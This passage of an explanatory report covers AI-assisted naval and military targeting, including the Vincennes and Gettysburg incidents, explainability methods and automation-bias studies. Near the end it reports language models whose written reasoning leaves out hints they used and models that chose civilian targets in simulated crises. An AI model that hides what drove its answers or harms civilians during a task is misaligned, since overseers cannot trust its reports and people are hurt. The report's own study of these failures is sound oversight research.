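| Strike group commander and staff | Include the cruiser in planning and stop the second shot | Criticised; individual measures undisclosed |
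| Fleet commander | Assess the combined risk of poor equipment and little training | Admitted failing to do so |
| The Navy's system managers and contractors | Find and correct the IFF software faults earlier | More than $55 million in corrections; no individual blamed in public |

Accounts differ on whether the Navy removed the captain, Hodges. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him of his post, while The Washington Times reports that he finished a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report doesn't say whether he was fired for cause. A senior official told reporters that measures ranged from withdrawing sailors' watch qualifications to procedures under military law, but saw no obligation to publish them. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote in endorsing the investigation that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk".

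The people blamed for the error were therefore only partly the same as those who could have prevented it. The captain deserves a large share of the blame, because he could have held fire and had reasons to doubt what he saw. Investigators found that the strike group's staff had enough information and time to intervene, and the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. But no captain could have added eight days of joint training or repaired identification software across the fleet. At the press briefing, a senior officer praised the contractors for quickly correcting software faults over the previous two years. Published accounts of the briefing don't mention who should have found the identification fault before the shootdown.

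## What officers need to understand about an AI system's output

The watch team on the USS Gettysburg could read its displays but didn't know that the identification equipment feeding them was malfunctioning. The team needed to know how far it could rely on that equipment that evening, and a full account of how it works would not have helped. People often use "explainability" for both knowing how a system works and knowing how far to rely on it, so a navy that orders "explainable AI" may receive something its watch officers can't use.

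### Five properties with similar names

Transparency is the extent to which people can inspect a system, including its training data, its rules and the factors it takes into account. Explainability is the extent to which people can learn why the system produced a particular output. A system can be transparent without being explainable. For example, a developer may publish all of a neural network's millions of numerical settings, but nobody can tell from them why the network labelled a trawler a missile boat.

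Predictability is how well someone who knows the system can say in advance what it will do under given conditions. A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. When a well-calibrated classifier labels 100 contacts with 80% confidence each, about 80 of the labels are correct. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, system version and people led to a decision. Even with a complete record of an engagement, it may be impossible to explain why the system produced the label that prompted it.

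| Person | Needs most | Typical question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch officer | Calibrated confidence, and an explanation short enough to check | How sure is this label, and what can I look at to test it? |
| Commander | Predictability | In which waters and weather does the system fail? |
| Legal adviser | An explanation of this output, with its evidence | Which facts make this contact a lawful target? |
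| Tester | Transparency and explainability | Is the system right for reasons that will hold at sea? |
| Investigator | Traceability | What was on the screen, who saw it and what did they do? |

What officers need to understand depends as much on the setting as on their role. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) contrast underwater operations with satellite operations. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can audit the calculations. Underwater, currents, salinity and the noise of marine life obscure the signals, the software's output is probabilistic, and operators may have to decide at once. Meerveld and Lindelauf conclude that people at sea need help interpreting probabilities, including displayed confidence levels.

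### A whaling boat in the periscope

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario in which a submarine on a surveillance mission scans the horizon with its optronic mast, an electronic periscope. Software detects three vessels and labels two of them civilian. Its two highest scores for the third are 28% for "training ship", which the paper treats as a civilian type, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. The screen shows a red box around this vessel and a warning that a wrong choice could endanger the submarine or civilians.

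The officer clicks a button marked "analyse", and the software logs the click. Two heatmaps appear over the image, one for each label, showing which parts of the vessel raised that label's score. The rigging raised the civilian score, and something at the bow raised the military one. A side panel gives the vessel's range, course and speed, and simulates both possibilities. A fishing boat moving this way would be on a collision course, while a military vessel would look like it was attacking. The officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way.

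The heatmaps come from a method called RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed for classifiers whose inner workings are unavailable. That suits a navy whose supplier keeps its model secret. The method works by hiding parts of the picture and observing how the score changes:

1. Draw a coarse grid, say eight cells by eight, and switch each cell on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to cover the photograph, soften the edges between cells and shift it by a random amount. The result is a mask that dims some parts of the picture and leaves others visible.
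3. Run the classifier on the masked photograph and record its score for one label, such as "patrol boat".
4. Repeat this with many different masks.
5. For each point in the photograph, average the scores of the copies in which that point was visible, and colour the points with the highest averages red.

In symbols, the importance of a point is approximately

(s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ) / (n × m̄)

where n is the number of masked copies, each s is the score for one copy, each m is how visible the point was in that copy (from 0 to 1), and m̄ is the average visibility. Suppose four copies score 0.30, 0.26, 0.08 and 0.04 for "patrol boat", and any given point is visible in half of them. If the bow is visible in the first two, its importance is 0.56 / 2 = 0.28. If the stern is visible in the first and last, its importance is 0.34 / 2 = 0.17. The bow therefore appears redder than the stern.

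The heatmap shows that the patrol boat score depends heavily on the bow. It doesn't identify the object there or show which label is correct, and a real patrol boat with a gun on its foredeck could produce a similar heatmap. The heatmap pointed the officer to the bow, but the officer resolved the question by looking at it and knowing what a harpoon looks like.

Petsiuk and colleagues warn against judging a heatmap by whether it looks sensible to a person, because a classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them. They test a heatmap by deleting parts of the image, starting with those marked reddest, and measuring how quickly the classifier's score falls. A steep fall is evidence that the heatmap marks what the classifier relies on.

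The submarine example is an illustrative design, and no crew used the system. The white paper demonstrates the classification and the heatmaps on one specially chosen photograph and presents schematic screens. This shows that engineers could build such an aid with existing methods, but it is unknown whether officers would recognise the harpoon more often with it than with a zoom function alone.

The classifier's labels also don't establish a ship's legal status. A navy's training ship can be a warship, and Iran's claim that the frigate Dena was on a training mission did not make it a civilian vessel. An officer who read "training ship" as "civilian" would be making a legal judgement that the classifier's score doesn't support.

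### Why a score is not the chance that a contact is hostile

Classifiers of this kind usually divide 100% among the types they were trained to recognize, so a score of 20% for "patrol boat" doesn't mean a 20% chance of an attack. This one was trained on 20 types from a database of naval vessels, apparently with no whaling boats among them, so any score it gave a whaling boat had to go to a wrong type. Even if the label were correct, officers still wouldn't know whose patrol boat it was or what its captain intended.

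Suppose instead that a system sorts contacts directly into hostile and harmless, and is right 95% of the time on both kinds. A ship meets 1,000 contacts, of which 5 are hostile. The system raises an alarm for 95% of the 5 hostile contacts, or 4.75 on average, and wrongly for 5% of the 995 harmless ones, or 49.75. That makes about 54 alarms, of which about 5 are correct. The chance that an alarm is correct is

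4.75 / (4.75 + 49.75) ≈ 9%.

An officer who knows only that the system is "95% accurate" could easily take an alarm to mean a 95% chance of an enemy. The true figure depends on how common hostile contacts are:

| Hostile contacts per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

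The software is the same in every row. A crew that sails from a quiet sea into a war zone could have good reason to treat the same alarm differently. Confidence scores that were well calibrated on a test set in which half the vessels were warships will be far too high on a peacetime patrol, unless someone adjusts them for the traffic there.

The system is still useful. In the first row, it misses a hostile contact only once in about 4,000 contacts, and it reduces the number that need urgent attention from 1,000 to 54. If a second sensor is also right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first system's, it will confirm about 4.5 of the correct alarms and 2.5 of the false ones. The chance that a contact flagged by both is hostile then rises to about 64%. But if both checks rely on the same faulty data, the second may add almost nothing.

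False alarms also affect how officers treat later warnings. CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, an article on naval intelligence, describes a watchstander who lost the tactical action officer's trust after a "boy who cried wolf" incident. The watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls and took nearly half the deployment to regain that trust. A classifier that produces 50 false alarms and five correct ones could lose an officer's trust just as quickly, and the officer might then hesitate over a correct one.

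### Whether a navy should insist on explanations

A captain needs reasons for an attack. If an AI system reports that a freighter has met enemy warships three times since March, a legal adviser can examine that claim, but neither the captain nor the adviser can do much with an output that reads only "hostile, 91%". *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) recounts that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016 so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems.

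Explanations can also reveal that a system is right for a bad reason. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to find out why a classifier had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heatmap highlighted the one black sheep. A naval classifier might learn to recognise missile boats by the harbour wall behind them in its training pictures. It would then do well on similar pictures but badly at sea. A heatmap that was red over the wall would show the tester this flaw before any ship received the software.

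The philosopher Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that explanations help designers and people who diagnose faults, but doubts that they help users much in combat. In his view, a user mainly needs to know when the system works and when it doesn't, and can learn this from testing and training without knowing why. Sailors already use missile defences this way without being able to repair them.

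Wood adds that explanations can do harm. In one example he cites, a classifier's heatmap of the evidence that a dog was a husky looked almost the same as its heatmap of the evidence that the dog was a flute. Someone shown only the first might have found it convincing. An explanation short enough to read in combat may leave out the factor that caused an error, while a complete one takes too long to read. He also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and put people in charge of systems they hardly know because the screen appears to explain everything.

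Wood's alternative is to make the user more like the handler of a military dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, but the handler has trained with it and knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but thinks a written guide to them would be of little use to a stranger.

The comparison is weakest where experience is hard to get. Buddy's owner soon finds out whether there was food in the bushes, but an officer may never learn whether a distant contact the software marked as hostile really was. On a peaceful patrol, there may be no hostile contacts to learn from. Crews also rotate, and a software update can suddenly change how a classifier behaves, so officers would need test results and records of past errors as well as familiarity with the system.

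Predictability is also not enough to judge an individual case. Tests can show that a classifier mislabels 2% of ferries in rain, but not whether the contact ahead is one of those ferries. The officer needs evidence about the contact to judge that. Still, if a navy had to choose between a classifier with well-tested limits but no heatmaps and one with heatmaps but no sea trials, it should choose the first. A commander can avoid using the first in conditions where it fails, but wouldn't know what those conditions are for the second.

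### Experiments on explanations

Researchers who build methods for explaining AI output rarely test them on people (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Most of the recent experiments with people involve civilians, but some of the tasks resemble an officer's.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system. The system combined an assessment of each car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications, much as a warship's software combines camera and radar data. Its advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

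Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice participants followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference. Written explanations led participants to follow correct advice more often, but didn't measurably help them reject wrong advice.

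Participants treated agreement between two assessments as proof, although both came from the same AI model. A ship's radar and camera are more independent than those assessments were. But if the software interprets both sensors' data using a false name from another ship's AIS broadcast, everything on the display may agree because of that one error. Fusion displays should therefore show which sources are independent.

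Whether an explanation helps also depends on the form of the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Participants got 37% right on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a separate test with 80 people and verbal logic questions, a language model's written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% and the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%.

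This is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, but find it harder to verify a description of a visual pattern. Recognising a vessel from a blurred image is closer to the visual puzzles, and assessing whether a tanker serves the enemy's navy is closer to the verbal ones. The evidence comes from small groups, but it suggests that written explanations are more promising for the legal adviser than for the person at the periscope.

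Explanations also helped when they showed the system's calculation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. Students who could see how the adviser had weighed fuel, speed and the risk of detection used its advice more accurately and decided faster. Labelling the adviser "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not help overall. When the adviser's stated confidence was lower, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

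*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task with 142 students and varied whether the system made a recommendation. Recommendations led to faster and more accurate choices, but made students worse at noticing when the information on the screen was wrong. A navy might accept that trade-off if its main concern is slow decisions, but if it worries more about corrupted information, it might have the software hold back its recommendation until the officer has looked at the information behind it.

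How people respond to an explanation may depend on whether it leads them to the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust it less. This is only a correlation, and the distrust may have come first, as it did for one participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence from a question-answering task, in which explanations that cited specific evidence increased "appropriate switching" by 12%.

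Experiments with soldiers are rarer. *Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes less readily when software, rather than human analysts, supplied the information, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

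The experiment found no automation bias, which is a reason not to assume that soldiers accept whatever a machine recommends. It provides weaker evidence on whether explanations improve decisions. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", but the closed gap shows only that people became as willing to rely on the software as on an analyst. That is an improvement if the software is as good as the analyst, but dangerous if it is worse. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and count how many the participants caught.

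Asking officers whether they trust a system does not replace testing how they use its output. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of an aid that recommended manoeuvres, found only a fairly weak relationship between people's trust in the aid and how often they followed it. The study suggests that displays might be more useful if they compared how closely another vessel would pass after each possible manoeuvre. An officer can check those distances against the radar.

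### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes an instruction that warns models against two kinds of unfaithful explanation, those that state reasons that played no real part in the answer and those that leave out something that did.

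To test for omissions, researchers can plant a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Another test found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were considerably more likely to mention a hint they had used than models that don't reason this way, but it used only one type of hint. These results cover a few models, and newer ones may behave differently. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a model's written reasoning diverges from its answer.

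Suppose an analyst asks a language model to assess a freighter and mentions that the staff already suspect it of carrying missiles. The model answers that it probably is, and cites a six-hour gap in the ship's AIS track. If the analyst's remark produced that answer, the TAO may mistake the staff's own suspicion, with a new justification attached, for a second, independent opinion.

The AIS gap may still be a good reason to search the freighter. Officers can check whether it occurred and whether it has an innocent explanation, and neither answer depends on how the model worked. They should therefore treat the model's reasons as claims to verify. An investigator who wants to know what caused the recommendation needs things such as the exact request and the same version of the model, so that the request can be rerun without the analyst's remark to see whether the conclusion changes.

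### A strike that nobody could trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a joint investigation with The Independent into whether AI had helped to select the target.

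There was reason to think AI had been used, because that same month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets of the strikes. When the journalists asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

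The second answer undermines the first, because an investigation that doesn't look for AI won't find any indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets. Two years later, the military could neither confirm nor rule out that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death.

A short record would have answered the journalists' question. Each strike needs an identifying number that links it to the target file, and the file needs to list every intelligence product the staff relied on and whether AI helped make it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Project Maven, has already adopted a standard label for AI-generated products, but the label helps investigators only if they can find out which images led to which strike.

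To find out whether AI caused the mistake, investigators would need the original images, the version of the model, its output and score, what the analyst saw on the screen, and any other evidence the analyst checked before someone approved the target. The software may have identified the car correctly while everyone overlooked the man beside it, which would call for a better check for bystanders. Or it may have marked an ordinary car as a military one, which would call for a better classifier or closer scrutiny of its labels.

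The file also needs an explicit entry when nobody used AI. If the staff leave the field blank, a later reader can't tell whether they used no AI or forgot to record it.

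## When human approval is a real decision

When officers approve targets out of habit, people are responsible for the strikes in name only. A complete strike file can show who approved a target and what was on the screen, but not whether that person actually made a decision. The entry is the same whether the officer compared the recommendation with the radar picture or clicked "approve" out of habit.

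### Three standards for the human role

The best-known standard is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. It has no agreed legal definition, but it usually means that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a system for its use of force to be their own decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact version in 2018, with two conditions. The first is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons. A classifier would fail this condition if it kept recommending an attack after the crew had logged the contact as a ferry. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it, which would not be possible if nobody in the navy understood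 the classifier's limits.

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a Pentagon directive requires weapon designers to make possible. This standard is weaker than control in one respect, because a commander can exercise judgement by switching on an automatic defence and then control none of its shots, but stricter in another, because someone can operate a weapon without thinking. A coalition of religious groups, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calls the phrase "ill-defined" and objects that the secretary of defence can change the policy without Congress. A House bill of July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would address only the second objection. It would make this standard a legal requirement, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring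 Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have worked with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two ideas and lets the required amount vary. Letting it vary is reasonable, since an incoming missile and a suspicious tanker call for different amounts of thought. But the phrase does not specify who decides what the context requires.

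| Standard | What it asks of people | Could a captain meet it by approving a target in ten seconds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control | Enough understanding, time and power to make the use of force their own decision | Only if the captain already knew a lot about the contact |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | As much judgement as the weapon and the mission call for | Possibly, if a commander exercised the judgement earlier |
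| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | As much of both as the circumstances call for | Perhaps against a missile, hardly against a tanker |

All three phrases come from debates about autonomous weapons. With decision support, a person always approves the attack, but the approval may not be a real decision.

### Five conditions, and what happens without each

An officer's approval is a decision only if the officer would have refused a bad recommendation. If the officer would have signed whatever the evidence showed, the signature adds nothing to the software's output. To refuse a bad recommendation, an officer needs time to examine it, information that could reveal the error, and the competence to recognise it. The officer also needs the authority to stop the attack by refusing, and protection from punishment for doing so.

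Suppose a frigate's software mistakes a ferry 60 kilometres away for an enemy missile boat and recommends firing. The officer has ten minutes to check a radar track and a ferry timetable, understands both, and can refuse to fire.

If the officer had five seconds instead of the ten minutes, they could read the label but not the timetable, and would give the same answer for a ferry as for a missile boat. The time needed depends on the check. Looking at a thermal image takes seconds, while establishing whether a tanker serves the enemy's navy may take hours.

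An officer who has the ten minutes but only the software's display can study the label and still has no way to discover the error. If the software mislabels five contacts in 100, this officer will approve all five, whereas an officer whose checks catch three of them will approve two. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. This rule is useful, but a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. A human analyst who relies on the same false AIS broadcast will repeat the software's mistake, while a separate AI model that analyses propeller noise might expose it.

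An incompetent officer could have enough time and the radar track but still not realise that a missile boat is unlikely to travel in a straight line between two ferry terminals at 18 knots. Competence also includes knowing how the software fails, for example that it confuses ferries with missile boats in rain. An admiral may have less of this knowledge than a petty officer.

Without authority, the officer may recognise the ferry but only be able to forward the recommendation with a comment. Whoever receives it then makes the real decision, and also needs time, information and competence. Having several people approve a target in turn is particularly dangerous, because each may assume that another has checked it.

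Finally, if the officer can refuse but the captain counts every refusal as timidity at promotion time, the officer will learn to approve doubtful targets. A navy may still ask for the reasons behind a refusal, provided it asks for the reasons behind approvals just as often. No regulation can remove the pressure that comes from the enemy, since an officer who refuses to fire at a real missile may die.

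The record of refusals offers a rough test. Suppose an officer has approved all 500 recommendations from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another. The chance that all 500 were correct is

0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 24,000, so the officer has almost certainly approved some bad ones. A few refusals would prove less, because the officer may have refused the wrong targets. Even a real decision can be a terrible one.

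### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq war, the US cruiser Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, a combat system that can track several hundred contacts at once. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, and the US had since revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence had warned of Iranian attacks around the 4 July holiday. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and at about 10:13 the Vincennes and another US warship opened fire on the boats.

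Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) uses the Navy's investigation, a Senate hearing and interviews with the ship's captain, Will Rogers, to reconstruct what followed. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
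| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | A new contact 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Crew members hear a report of an F-14 fighter on the internal net |
| 10:18 | 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable and rules out Flight 655 because it is late |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14, and an assistant adds that label to the large screens |
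| 10:21 | 7,000 feet | The air warfare officer tells headquarters he intends to fire at 20 miles; the captain acknowledges a warning that the aircraft may be commercial |
| 10:22 | 8,400 feet, rising to 10,000 | Several people report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet, rising to 12,000 | The captain holds fire inside 20 miles and looks for radar emissions, but finds none |
| 10:24 | Still climbing, at about 380 knots | The supervisor sees 7,800 feet and a descent; the captain turns the firing key |

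The cruiser's crew sent repeated warnings to the airliner on military and civilian distress frequencies and received no answer. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

The aircraft never descended. Aegis also recorded only a Mode III identification code, which airliners send, while the supervisor had seen a Mode II code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators found that the Mode II code likely came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. The supervisor had selected the departing aircraft as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the equipment kept querying the area around the airport.

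Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The records that Dotterway presents don't show Aegis making that identification. They show a climbing track and a code that military aircraft can also send, and the contact was labeled "unknown-assumed enemy", so somebody still had to infer from the data that it was an airliner.

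The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. The weapons officer's display on the Sides showed a code that indicated a commercial flight. The ship's captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of its course and lack of radar emissions. Nobody passed this assessment to the Vincennes.

### Human error and the design of Aegis

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the main causes were human. The investigators blamed stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data. They said crew members who expected an attack had fitted the evidence to that expectation, which they called "scenario fulfilment". They found no negligence and judged that Rogers, who had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, had acted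 prudently on what his crew told him. They added that he might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

Rogers explained the reports of a descent differently. Aegis had first numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides had entered the same aircraft on the shared data link as 4131, and Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone. A US destroyer then happened to assign 4474 to a Navy attack jet descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?", an operator typed it in and read out the jet's movements instead of the airliner's.

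Dotterway's analysis supports this account. Ship's data show that at 10:22 someone called up track 4474, which was then 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, while the airliner was about 25 miles away. But the mix-up doesn't easily account for the supervisor's reading of 7,800 feet two minutes later. Some crew members may instead have mistaken the falling range for a falling altitude. Nobody recorded the conversations on the ship's internal net, so the question will probably stay open.

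*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024/25) traces the crew's errors to choices that developers made more than a decade earlier. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued for a display that would show how fast a contact's altitude was changing, but the finished system didn't have one. Operators in combat had to subtract one reading from another in their heads or on paper. For Flight 655, readings of 7,000 feet at 10:21 and 12,000 feet at 10:23 give a climb of 2,500 feet a minute, which an upward arrow could have shown at a glance.

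Ding attributes such flaws to the "waterfall" method of development, in which engineers fix the specification first and users try the product only near the end. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements in just one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors later criticised the sea tests as unrealistic because crews could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. The Navy's 153-page report on the disaster refers to Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

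Ding's argument is strongest on altitude, because an arrow, or an alert that a track number had changed, would have addressed the errors the crew seems to have made. It is weaker on the timetable, since no altitude display would have shown the supervisor that the flight was late. The Sides had no Aegis, yet its officers read the climb correctly, which suggests that the gun battle mattered as well as the screens. The two explanations are compatible, because stress makes mistakes more likely and display design partly determines which mistakes a stressed person makes.

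The crew of the Vincennes had correct data but assigned the airliner a code, and perhaps an altitude, that belonged to other aircraft. They were not following a machine's instruction when they fired, nor did they distrust Aegis, since they believed they were reporting what it showed. A human check can therefore introduce an error that the machine's output did not contain. The crew of USS Gettysburg came closer to deferring to a machine when it relied on a faulty picture.

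Rogers had the authority to refuse and used it for a while, letting the aircraft come well inside 20 miles. But he lacked time and information from outside his own combat information centre. No friendly aircraft was in position to identify the contact by sight, and everyone who told him the aircraft was descending was reading from the same system.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Researchers distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from a machine, and in an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alarm. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. Officers can make either mistake, and training that only teaches them to be suspicious might reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

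Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested both on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They had ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

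In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers included only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public's rates hardly differed.

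The figures for algorithm aversion were almost equal, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. They are hard to interpret because Kahn and colleagues counted correct advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. The totals used to calculate the percentages are about as large as the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so these totals seem to include many trials in which the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The researchers say the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

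The result on automation bias is more solid, and it agrees with the Israeli targeting experiment, which found no such bias among soldiers. But the study doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the other group, and they took part three years later, when young people had far more experience of AI. They were also students identifying pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes. The study did not test errors of omission, which may be the greater danger on a long, quiet watch.

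A more accurate system doesn't solve the problem by itself. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 300 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### Army and Navy practice with similar systems

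Organisations can also teach people to defer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Navy's Aegis with the Army's Patriot air defence system. Both have manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out threats for a person to engage. In automatic mode, a person can stop an engagement.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training relied on rote drills. During the invasion of Iraq the next year, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado, killing both aviators, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. These were three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the conflict, according to Ding.

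In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the false target. The operators were formally in the loop, but they had learned to react fast and trust the system. A British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Ding adds that exercises before the war had exposed faults in how Patriot identified friendly aircraft. With so little time and no good second source of information, even a sceptical operator would have struggled to overrule the system.

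The Navy gives people more to do. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help identify an aircraft even when the software could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. But the manual also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". That instruction leaves them little more room for judgement than an automatic setting would. The manual was written after the Vincennes disaster, in which the aircraft that did not reply was an airliner.

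The comparison shows that people using a machine with the same settings can put very different amounts of thought into their decisions. It can't establish which service has the safer practice, because the two fought in different wars and faced different traffic.

### Recommendations from language models

People who approve a recommendation also need to know what kinds of mistakes to expect, and language models can err in ways that a radar display can't. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for the parties to simulated international crises that unfolded over several turns. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those available at the end of 2026.

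Drinkall ran 90 simulations set in three regions of the world. All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, which breached the principle of distinction. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall also gave the models' actions a simulated value for civilian casualties, which rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

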